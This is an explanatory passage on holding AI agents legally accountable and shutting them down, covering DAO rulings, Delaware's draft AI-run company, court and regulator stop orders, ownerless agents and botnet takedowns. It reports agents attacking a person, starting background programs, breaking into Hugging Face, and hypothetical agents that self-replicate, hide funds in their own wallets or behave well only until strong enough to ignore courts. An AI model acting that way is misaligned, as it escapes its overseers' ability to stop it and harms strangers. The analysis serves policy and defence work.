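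The partnership looks best for the victim only because one of its members is a millionaire. Anyone with $6 million and a good lawyer would refuse to join, leaving only judgment-proof members. If a court could reach $2,000 from each of the 500, the firm could collect at most another $1 million, and would have to pursue 500 people to get it. A registered cooperative required to carry $5 million of insurance would serve victims better than either form alone.

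Members of groups that don't do business for profit usually face less risk of personal liability. If the 500 were neighbours whose agent only organised a rota for the community garden, California would probably treat them as a non-profit association, and membership alone would not make them liable for its debts. They could lose that protection if the agent started selling vegetables and they shared the proceeds.

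### What courts have decided about DAOs

In November 2021 a thief used a phishing email to steal keys from a developer of bZx, a service for lending cryptocurrency and trading it with borrowed money, and then took about $55 million. Users who had lost money sued for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. They named the founders, as well as investors who allegedly held governance tokens, which carry votes. In March 2023 a federal court in San Diego decided that such holders could be partners in a general partnership. The law firm Proskauer notes that this could make them jointly and severally liable, and that the court was apparently the first to consider in any depth what a DAO is under state law.

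The court was deciding a motion to dismiss, so it assumed the users' account was true and asked only whether the case could go on. It did not find anyone careless, and it did not order any token holder to pay.

The same group later became Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, accused it of offering illegal trading. According to the CFTC, the founders had handed control to the DAO because they thought this would put the business beyond regulators' reach. The CFTC delivered its lawsuit through the help chat on the group's website and a post on its forum. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542 and an order to take the website down. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains that the court accepted the CFTC's case for treating Ooki DAO as an unincorporated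 association under California law. The judgment shows that a court can hold a DAO liable as a group, but it carries less weight because nobody argued the other side.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* concerned a much larger business. Lido pools people's ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and "stakes" it, depositing it to help validate transactions in return for a reward. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money, and claimed that the tokens were unregistered securities. He sued the DAO and four investors, which Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* names as Andreessen Horowitz, Paradigm, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures. On 18 November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria let the case proceed against the DAO and the first three investors. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that the court relied mainly on the allegation that these three had "meaningfully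 participated" in running Lido. Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because Samuels had not alleged enough involvement.

If other courts follow this reasoning, a driver who bought a few tokens and never voted would be fairly safe from liability, but an investor who helped run the group would not. That would be a reasonable way to divide liability, but it could discourage members from taking part. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented in the Ooki case partly because her colleagues had defined the group's members as the holders who voted. Under that definition, a holder who voted to stop a dangerous agent would join the group liable for it, while a holder who ignored the problem would not.

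In California, a new partner is not personally liable for debts the partnership took on before they joined. Someone who became a partner by buying tokens would still be exposed to liability for what the agent did afterwards. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that a buyer who became a partner in a group with old debts would face almost limitless exposure, which seems too pessimistic for California.

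### Giving a DAO a legal form

The same post recommends registering the group as an entity that protects its investors, and several states have made this easier. Since July 2021, Wyoming has let a DAO register as a limited liability company. The DAO must have a local representative to receive legal papers and must publicly identify the automatic contracts it uses. Those contracts must also be changeable, which matters if one of them is paying for an agent that has gone wrong.

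In 2024 Wyoming added a second form, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, for groups of at least 100 members. It is a legal person, and its members do not owe its debts merely because they are members. It may trade, but it must use the profits for its common purpose rather than pay dividends. There are enough drivers to qualify, at 500, but they would have to be paid for their work rather than share the profit.

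These statutes give the victim an entity to sue and an address for serving legal papers, but they don't require the group to have any money. In the example, the warehouse firm would collect the same $200,000 from a Wyoming DAO as from a cooperative, and could no longer argue that the members were partners.

### A manager, a vote or nobody

Members of a cooperative usually elect a board, which appoints a manager, and the manager can switch an agent off without asking anyone. In a general partnership, each partner has an equal say in management, so any partner with the password could stop the agent, and any other could start it again. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), stopping the agent may require a vote of the token holders.

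A vote can be much slower than software. Suppose the damage to the warehouse firm builds up at $100,000 an hour for 50 hours, and a driver notices after the first hour. An officer with standing power to halt the agent can keep the loss to $100,000 by acting immediately. If the members have to vote for 48 hours first, the loss reaches $4.9 million. If a needless halt costs the group $2,000 in missed jobs, it would take 2,400 of them to cost as much as that one delay.

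In September 2021, Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service governed by its token holders, began giving some users tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens they weren't owed. The holders had approved a software update that contained a bug. The founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had the power to switch the payments off and that any correction had to go through a seven-day voting process.

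Faster votes are a risky remedy. Beanstalk, another cryptocurrency project, had an emergency rule that let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal one day after its submission. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to obtain enough votes, and passed a proposal that emptied the project's funds. Beanstalk lost about $180 million. When people can buy votes, a waiting period is one of the few protections the other members have.

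It makes more sense to let a few people stop the agent and to require a vote for anything more. At Lido, for example, a small committee can pause withdrawals for a limited number of days while token holders decide what to do. An officer who can only pause an agent has little to gain from abusing that power. But the power should last as long as the agent is running. When a thief took more than $100 million from the exchange Balancer in November 2025, its developers could pause some of the newer pools of money but not many of the older ones, because their power to pause those had expired.

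All of this evidence comes from financial software, where each side can see the losses within minutes. Driver-owned platforms would match the example more closely, but they offer little evidence about speed, and none seems to have published an account of having to stop software that was harming outsiders. The Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing service that New York drivers launched in 2021, gave each driver one vote, but an elected board and paid staff ran the business. This structure suggests that even people who care a great deal about democratic control don't put daily operations to a vote.

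Sometimes nobody can stop a program. In 2020 more than a thousand volunteers took part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to change the core contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, but in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because contracts that nobody can own or control are not property. A capable language model is far too large to run inside such a contract, so an agent still needs a computer that somebody can shut down. But the contract could hold the agent's money and keep paying for computers after every member of the group had lost interest.

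### The algorithmic corporation

A group could also register a company and let AI run it, as in the algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose. The company could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would give its digital certificate to an AI acting as the top manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AI systems. An act would count as the company's only if it carried the certificate.

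The company would appeal to owners because they could let an agent use some of their money without giving it access to all of it. Owners would have limited liability by default, though they could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For victims, the company would provide thin identity, because the certificate leads to a human owner, and thick identity, because the company is a lasting unit that a court can penalise.

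The argument behind the claim about penalties is that an AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and in this scheme it can hold them only through the company. The company's manager therefore has a reason to share permissions only with AI systems that have the same goals, and to check on them, because one with different goals could spend the company's assets or get it sued. Companies that do this badly run out of money and disappear. Those that remain can be expected to act like a single agent with consistent goals, and to avoid harming people because paying damages would leave less money for those goals.

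Arbel and colleagues address three objections to their proposal: that it treats software too much like a person, that an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough not to, and that AI systems could gradually take wealth and power away from humans. The second is the most serious for this argument, because the threat of losing money restrains an AI only while it expects the threat to be enforced. A company that has done well for years has more assets for a court to seize, but the AI managing it can also use those assets if it decides to ignore the court.

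An agent may need the certificate to sign a contract, but it can corrupt a warehouse's records without one. If it leaves the certificate out, the company has legally done nothing, and the warehouse firm must again look for whoever runs the agent. Competition would not help the firm much either, since a badly run company may do its damage before it goes bankrupt.

### Delaware's AI-run company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million businesses, is considering something similar. After the legislature passed a resolution, the state's AI commission set up a subcommittee to design a test scheme, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI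 agent manages "without routine human supervision or intervention". Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced the bill. Spotlight Delaware expects that to happen in 2027.

Each AIC would have exactly one owner, which the draft calls its member. The general rules allow this to be a person, but the test scheme would admit only entities organised under Delaware law, so an individual would have to form a company first. The 500 drivers would also have to form a company, which would be the AIC's single member. The applicant must also name one individual as its contact with the state.

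Software has no guilty mind, so the draft presumes that the agent intended whatever it did and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent knew anything it could work out from its training. A victim of an AIC would therefore find it much easier to prove intention than somebody suing a hobbyist would.

Collecting the money is less certain. The member would not owe the AIC's debts if the AIC had enough capital when the harm occurred. The member would lose this protection if it used the AIC for fraud, for a violation of law it knew or should have known about, or for business it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. But the draft also requires the member to keep adding capital whenever the AIC's debts exceed its assets, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this would require the drivers' company to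 contribute the missing $4.8 million, leaving it with very little protection. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who did most of the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that the AIC should protect its owners as any limited liability company does, so he probably did not intend this.

Even on the literal reading, the warehouse firm could collect only from the drivers' company, not the drivers. Much therefore depends on how much cash an AIC must hold at the start, which the draft leaves to Delaware's Secretary of State to decide. Zeberkiewicz would allow an AIC to do almost anything a company can do, apart from banking. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he replied that he didn't believe a company would do that in the real world. A minimum that suits a coding service would be far too low for a power plant.

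The rules on stopping an AIC are stronger. The applicant must swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent. The Secretary of State could suspend the test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve, and a creditor could ask a court to do so. The AIC would also dissolve if the member ceased to exist, which partly deals with agents that outlive their owners. The draft does not say how quickly the member must act, so a company that needed a 48-hour vote to terminate its agent could apparently qualify.

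Supporters mainly argue that agents are already doing business and that it is better to have them where authorities can see them. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write that a legal identity gives responsibility and damages "a defined target". Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the state's partnership with industry, and Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, would chair the committee that admits applicants. Stan (2026) points out this overlap in *Delaware AIC*. The state also has money at stake, since company taxes and fees provide about a third of its revenue and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year.

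On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), he is concerned that owners and investors could escape liability, and his inquiry could lead to federal limits on such schemes. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, has called the protection for owners too generous.

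The draft also does less than the algorithmic corporation to identify the humans involved. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its member's name and contact details, its registration number, and an address for complaints. But the member would be another Delaware company, and Delaware doesn't require a limited liability company to name its owners in its public filing. The state could ask applicants for more, but the draft exempts what they submit from public-records requests. The AIC would make its disclosures only to those it does business with, so a warehouse firm whose records the agent had corrupted from outside would not receive them.

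## Who can be ordered to shut an agent down

Applicants to Delaware's test scheme would have to swear that they could terminate their agent, but ordinary owners make no such promise. Shutting down an agent by order requires someone with the legal power to give the order, someone with a duty to obey it, and someone able to carry it out. A company that runs its own agents can usually be ordered to stop them and can do it. With a private agent, the duty and the ability often belong to different people. The firm that rents out the server could switch the server off in minutes but may have no duty to, while an owner under a court order may be unable to comply because they have lost the password.

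A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, to more than five years in prison, but the service's unchangeable contracts kept running. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) use his case to illustrate an "incapacitation gap", where the authorities can find the responsible person but that person cannot alter the system. In an "accountability gap", the authorities cannot find anyone to give an order to. Better tracing would close the accountability gap but not the incapacitation gap. Hu and Rong conclude that rules for such systems have to be built into the technology. That seems premature for most private agents, which run on one machine that somebody can switch off.

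### What a stop order might ask for

Shutting down an agent can mean several things. The owner can end the process, so the software stops calling the model, though anyone with access to the machine can start it again. A bank or email company can revoke the agent's credentials, which leaves it running but unable to use that service. A model provider can cut off access to the model, and a host can suspend the rented machine. A developer can recall a version of the software or the model, which is meant to affect every copy at once.

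The EU's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply of a system, from recall, which gets it returned, taken out of service or disabled. A withdrawal does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

An order to stop an agent should also cover anything the agent has started, such as the background programs that Ash set up in *Agents of Chaos*. It should forbid deletion too, since MJ Rathbun's owner wiped the machine and destroyed the best evidence about the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

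### From the owner to the internet provider

If Shambaugh had gone to court on the day of the attack, the court would not have known who owned Rathbun, although the owner could have stopped the agent with one command. English courts sometimes grant an injunction against a person they can describe but not name. The publisher Bloomsbury obtained one in 2003 against whoever had taken unpublished copies of a Harry Potter novel. In an emergency, an American federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days at first. But American courts are very reluctant to forbid speech before a trial has found it unlawful, and would much more readily stop an agent that was deleting a stranger's files.

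GitHub could have suspended the agent's account in minutes under its own terms, but forcing it to do so would have been harder. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a default judgment against a former client over defamatory reviews, yet California's Supreme Court, citing Section 230, refused to make the review site Yelp remove them.

An injunction against the owner might also bind the firms that serve the agent. Under the federal rules, it covers anyone who knows about the order and is "in active concert or participation" with the defendant. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), an appeals court in Chicago held that this did not include a complaints website that had merely left defamatory posts up. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a court in New York held that it did include Cloudflare, which kept helping visitors reach a pirate music site after it learned of the order. On that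 reasoning, a model provider that keeps answering an agent's requests, or a host that supplies computing power for as long as the agent runs, looks more like Cloudflare than like the complaints website.

English courts can order a firm to help stop others' wrongdoing even if the firm has done nothing wrong. The owner of the Cartier brand obtained orders that made internet providers block websites selling fakes. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court decided that the brand owner, not the internet providers, had to pay for the blocking. That is fair to the providers, but few individuals could afford the cost.

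Courts can also freeze money. A bank that knows about an English freezing order must not pay out the frozen funds. US federal courts have less power to do this, because the Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano* (1999) that they generally cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment when the claimant wants only damages.

If the agent runs at home, the internet provider can cut it off from everyone, but only by disconnecting the household. France tried to let an administrative agency disconnect people accused of illegal downloading. In 2009 its Constitutional Council ruled that only a court could do this, because internet access is so important to free expression.

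The times below are rough estimates of how long the technical step takes. Getting the order would usually take days or weeks.

| Who receives the order | Main legal route | Time to carry it out | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Injunction, or seizure of the machine by police if they suspect a crime | Seconds | Nothing, unless copies or background programs are running |
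| Account provider | Its own terms, or a court order where the law allows one | Minutes | Act through its other accounts |
| Model provider | Its own terms, or an injunction that binds it | Minutes | Continue if it already has another model |
| Host | Its own terms, a notice of illegal content in the EU, or an injunction | Minutes | Nothing from that machine |
| Payment company | Freezing order | Minutes for purchases, perhaps weeks for a prepaid server | Anything that costs no money |
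| Internet provider | Blocking or disconnection order | Hours or days | Work on files on the home machine |

The hosting company would have been the best firm to order to shut Rathbun down, because the agent ran on a rented server and switched between several companies' models. Shambaugh did not know who the host was, so he would first have needed an order for GitHub to disclose its connection records. If an agent runs in someone's home, it is usually better to order the companies that provide its accounts, because they can stop it from reaching strangers without cutting off the internet for the owner's family.

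### What regulators can stop

Regulators have also gained some powers to stop agents, but these mostly apply to companies. If a national authority finds that an AI system breaks the AI Act's rules and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order the responsible business to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. That is slow for an agent, since Rathbun's owner had come forward within six days. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to correct, disable or recall faulty ones on their own initiative. That duty is among the core obligations that lawmakers agreed to postpone to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026).

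The authority usually has no power under the Act to order a private owner to stop running an agent, because someone who runs one for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. The Act also exempts most free and open-source systems, probably including OpenClaw.

The European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Where necessary, it can ask a model's provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a strong power over a company such as OpenAI, but it is poorly suited to stopping one agent, because withdrawing a popular model would also halt the agents of many owners who had done nothing wrong.

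China's guidelines of May 2026 take a similar approach. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the authorities are to decide where agents may be used in sensitive sectors, and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls there. For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A hobbyist in China would therefore most likely hear from a platform rather than an official. The guidelines are not law, so a regulator would need to rely on legislation to compel a recall.

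In Europe, the data protection authority may be the regulator with the best claim to jurisdiction over a private owner. EU data protection law exempts purely household activities, but in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had published details about her colleagues on an open website. A data protection authority can ban someone from processing personal data. If an agent like Rathbun published a European's personal details, the authority might be able to order the agent's owner to stop. However, journalism has separate protection, and the authority would still need to find the owner.

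### A company's model or an open-weight model at home

The simplest way to stop an agent that depends on a company's model is to cut off its access to the model. The provider can do this for one account or for every agent that uses a faulty version.

Nobody can remotely shut down an open-weight model running on a home computer. Its developer can remove the official download and publish a warning, but existing copies keep working. Hu and Rong write that other people publish modified versions within days of a release, and that the original developer has no relationship with their users.

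How much an owner loses by giving up a company's model depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

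The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its files came out on 4 November, and the figure grew by a day each day after that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index in May and found an average lag of four months since January. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*).

These figures describe the best open-weight models, which hardly anyone can run at home. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of nearly sixty 24 GB graphics cards. For home hardware, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.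 The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

If that estimate still holds, an agent on a good home computer in December 2026 is about as capable as the best agents were between December 2025 and June 2026. Rathbun published its attack in February 2026, so a home agent could probably do the same today, and no model provider could stop it. The lag gives defenders some time to prepare for new abilities, but it does not make older ones harmless. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

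### Agents that nobody owns

An agent is ownerless if it is still running and no identifiable person controls it. The simplest cause is the owner's death. An ownerless agent with its own income could keep running the longest.

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, ask who has "override power", the ability to stop or change a system. They place agents on a scale of "infrastructural hardness", which measures how well the underlying technology resists intervention by any one party. An agent on an ordinary cloud server is at the soft end, however capable it is, because the host can turn it off. They put Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, at the hard end. Its agents keep their keys in sealed hardware, issue digital tokens to pay for their computing and can create new agents. Hu and Rong write that even the original developers cannot terminate these agents.

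Truth Terminal, an agent created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, falls somewhere in between. It received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its supporters launched a token that was briefly worth $1 billion. But the agent depended on an X account, which X could have suspended at any time.

Even in the hardest cases, a court that could not end an agent's process could still try to cut the agent off from its money and its audience. Hu and Rong point out that these agents depend on token buyers and suppliers of computing power. Hu and Fangting (2026) write in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that such an agent freezes when it can no longer pay, though anyone can revive it by sending money. Spore.fun's agents also use social media accounts. Hu and Rong therefore go too far when they call traditional accountability mechanisms "categorically inapplicable" to these cases.

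Spore.fun's agents have no off switch because people built them that way. Lopez instead imagines an agent called Lucy that moves money into a wallet only it controls, copies itself to a rented server and then reproduces. In November 2026 he wrote that nobody had yet documented such a system, but that current technology would allow one. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not go that far. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, their model stayed on OpenAI's own computers, where somebody could have shut it down. An agent that harms strangers years after its owner's death is also still hypothetical.

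Hyperdimensional expects ownerless agents to arrive anyway, partly because its author has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release them. A court may be unable to make someone stop an agent they have lost control of, but a legislature could act before anyone is hurt by making it unlawful to launch an agent that nobody can stop. The releaser would then be liable for the launch, even if they could do nothing about the agent afterwards.

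Hyperdimensional opposes a complete ban on ownerless agents, arguing that it would push the useful ones into crime. It proposes giving each agent a lasting identifier, freezing the assets of agents that commit crimes, and barring those agents from legitimate business. It also considers barring every ownerless agent that runs on the same model as an offender, to give AI systems a reason to make their successors behave well. That would punish harmless agents and the people who use them for what another agent did.

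Another proposal is to ensure that somebody always inherits the agent. Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, under which every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir does not claim the agent in time, a community of verified people elects a steward, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a common body. English law already has a similar rule for property that nobody inherits, which passes to the Crown, though the Crown can refuse it. A public office could act as default custodian for agents, with a duty only to pause them, preserve their records and look for an heir, since officials could not reasonably be expected to run a dead person's agent.

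Leibo and colleagues doubt that requiring an owner or guardian will be enough, because either can disappear. They suggest requiring some agents to hold registered capital or insurance, and to have bank accounts that close when empty. They also warn that a penalized agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes one company and opens another.

Expiring credentials can cut off an agent's access without a custodian. Suppose an agent's access to its accounts lasts 30 days and only a human can renew it. If the owner always renews on the last day and then dies at a random point in the cycle, the agent loses access 15 days later on average, and after 30 days at most. A shorter period would cut off access sooner, but it would also cut off more agents whose owners were only ill or travelling. A warning to a second person, named in advance, would prevent many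 of those mistakes. Even after losing access to its accounts, the agent could still work on its own machine.

### When the order is a mistake

A complaint about an agent may be wrong or malicious. A business could report a rival's agent to get it switched off during a busy week, so owners need a way to object.

Courts offer owners the most protection. An owner who learns of a federal restraining order can ask the court to lift it on two days' notice to the person who obtained it. The court normally requires that person to put up security in case the order is wrong. If a freelancer's agent earns $300 a day, a mistaken 14-day shutdown costs the freelancer $4,200. In the United States, compensation is usually limited to the security, so a $1,000 bond would leave the freelancer $3,200 short. English courts normally make the claimant promise to pay for any loss that a mistaken order causes, which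 is better for the owner if the claimant can pay.

Regulators' decisions also come with safeguards, but these mainly protect businesses. Under EU product rules, a business normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. If the authority recalls a model and a private owner's agent stops as a result, the owner has no such chance to respond.

Companies can shut an agent down fastest, and the owner has weaker rights against them. In the EU, a host that suspends a customer over illegal content or a breach of its terms must give reasons, and larger online platforms must give the customer at least six months to complain. It is unclear whether a model provider counts as a host. If it does not, the owner must rely mostly on the contract, which may limit compensation to about a year's fees.

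Legislators could adapt a tested procedure from American copyright law. A host that receives a copyright complaint removes the material and tells the customer, who can send a counter-notice that gives a name and address and accepts a court's jurisdiction. The host then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant has gone to court. A similar rule for agents would also help identify anonymous owners, who would have to come forward to get their agents back. The wait should probably be shorter, though, because two weeks is a long time to lose a harmless agent.

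Shutting an agent down can also hurt people outside the dispute. If a daughter's agent pays her elderly father's bills and reorders his medicine, stopping it suddenly may harm him more than the agent harmed anyone else. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that people trust to settle disputes, even after its owner dies. The agent or the world around it might change so that its rulings become harmful, but by then many people could depend on it. They also note that American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan grew so attached to their bomb-disposal robots that some risked their lives to protect the robots. People may likewise resist an order to stop an agent they have lived with for years.

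Courts can reduce this harm by ordering only what is necessary. If the father's agent has been sending a neighbour's bank details to strangers, a judge could block its outgoing email at once but let it keep paying the pharmacy for a week while the daughter arranges for someone else to do it.

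## Acting on thousands of owners at once: botnet takedowns

A court order can stop one agent, or all the agents of one owner. It is far less useful when agents belonging to thousands of owners start doing the same harm on the same day, because no court could find and hear all the owners in time. Police have faced a similar problem for years with botnets, networks of computers that someone controls, usually without the owners' knowledge. The owners are victims, but their computers keep attacking other people until someone intervenes.

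### How a botnet works

An attacker first gets a malicious program onto many machines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes malware whose makers often tricked people into downloading it. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, instead logs in to cameras, video recorders and routers that still have their factory passwords.

Each infected machine then contacts a control server at regular intervals to fetch commands. It usually finds the server by its domain name, so the attacker can move to a new server without updating the infected machines. A single command can make the whole network flood a website with traffic, send spam or install more malware. Gootloader's operators sold access to infected computers to ransomware gangs, and at least 44 American victims lost a total of about $28.8 million.

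A botnet also depends on owners neglecting their devices. An infected camera still films the front door, so its owner has little reason to check it, and the people it attacks don't know whose camera it is. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* that more than 87 per cent of Mirai-infected internet addresses were in consumer broadband networks. Most of the machines therefore belong to people who have no security staff and don't know their devices are infected.

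### Four ways to respond

Police can seize the control server or get a court order redirecting its domain names to a police server. The infected machines then connect to a server the police control and get no more orders from the criminals. But the malware stays on the machines, and a criminal who finds another way to reach them can take control again.

Whoever runs the replacement server can also answer the machines' requests with a command to stop or delete the malware. This is more effective, but it changes a private person's computer.

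An internet provider can isolate the customer by putting the connection in a "walled garden", where the customer can reach only a page explaining the problem and a few approved websites. The provider is well placed to do this because it knows which customer was using which internet address.

The mildest response is to warn owners and leave the rest to them. Warnings usually go through internet providers, but in 2010 Dutch police used the Bredolab botnet to display one directly on infected computers.

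### From a stop command to deletion

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. It had infected more than 2 million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that in April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government seize 29 domain names and redirect them to a substitute server. The court also issued a temporary restraining order that allowed the government to tell infected machines to stop running the malware.

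The government could have deleted Coreflood in the same way but was wary of doing so. Barry Greene, whose non-profit ran the substitute server, told Krebs on Security that officials "didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit". According to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently*, the malware restarted whenever the computer did, so the server had to keep repeating the exit command. Even so, signals from infected American machines fell by nearly 90 per cent in about ten days. The court then extended the arrangement with a preliminary injunction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*.

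Permanently removing Coreflood from a computer required the owner's permission. eWeek's *FBI Begins Disinfecting Coreflood from User PCs* (2011) reported about 19,000 uninstall commands. Only about two dozen owners had consented, so most of those machines must have belonged to large organisations. Asking permission works when one signature covers hundreds of computers, but is very slow with households. Coreflood does not appear to have recovered.

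Prosecutors who wanted a search warrant instead of an injunction were limited by Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which generally let a judge authorise searches only within the judge's own district, one of 94. Since December 2016, one judge has been able to authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country if the computers are in at least five districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give each owner a copy of the warrant, though a judge can let them delay. Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the change, objecting that a single warrant could let the government hack into thousands or even millions of computers.

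The amended rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying information, but does not mention deletion. Prosecutors have treated removing malware as a way of seizing it, and judges have accepted this.

The Emotet takedown showed that police in one country can change computers in many others. Emotet spread through email attachments and installed other criminals' malware. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers. Germany's federal police, working with prosecutors in Frankfurt, used the servers to send infected computers a file that removed Emotet on 25 April. About 1.6 million computers had been infected, including more than 45,000 in the United States. The Justice Department stressed that foreign police, not the FBI, had replaced the malware. Authorities warned owners through hosting companies and other countries' police. Emotet's operators rebuilt it that November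 with help from another botnet, TrickBot.

The KV botnet consisted mostly of old home and office routers that no longer received security updates. Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon used it to disguise attacks on American infrastructure. In December 2023 the FBI, with warrants from a federal court in Texas, deleted the malware from hundreds of routers and blocked them from contacting the botnet. Restarting a router removed the block and left it open to reinfection. The FBI notified owners afterwards, often through their internet providers. By November 2024 the security firm SecurityScorecard had reported that the hackers were rebuilding the network.

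PlugX, another tool of Chinese state hackers, could delete itself on command. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia found the server controlling it in September 2023, and that French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. The FBI tested the deletion command and then obtained nine warrants in Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks by January 2025, and owners were to hear about it through their internet providers. The Record reports that authorities delayed public disclosure until January, so some owners may have waited months to learn that the FBI had sent commands to their computers.

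Outside the United States, the French-led operation sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses in ten countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. This version of PlugX also spreads on USB sticks, so an infected stick could reinfect a cleaned computer.

### The takedowns of 2026

The main takedowns of 2026 used several of these methods together. In March the U.S. government seized a few dozen domain names from SocksEscort, which had infected thousands of home routers and used them for fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware*. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes a week in June when police from several countries acted against malware that criminals rented to one another. The police cleaned infected WordPress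 sites and notified the victims, according to the RCMP's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* (2026). In July the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a proxy network linked to the Popa botnet, according to Poireault's *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (2026).

The most instructive case was Sality, because it had no control server to seize and its infected machines passed orders directly to one another. According to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026), it infected more than 11 million devices in 23 years, and more than 15,000 were still connected at the end.

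CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the security company cut off the machines infected with Sality on 31 August. Each machine kept a list of publicly reachable infected machines and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Those that answered gained reputation, and those that repeatedly failed to answer were dropped from the list. Sality never checked who was answering, so CrowdStrike could join the network, get the real entries removed and insert its own servers instead. CrowdStrike could not reach most infected machines because they were behind firewalls, so it had to wait for them to make contact.

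CrowdStrike's method isolated the machines without cleaning them, so malware already on them kept working, including a program that replaces a copied cryptocurrency address with the criminal's own. Sality accepted new programs only if they carried its operator's digital signature, which probably explains why nobody sent a removal program. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected machines, is working with internet providers to warn owners. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that the operator is still at large and might try to rebuild the botnet.

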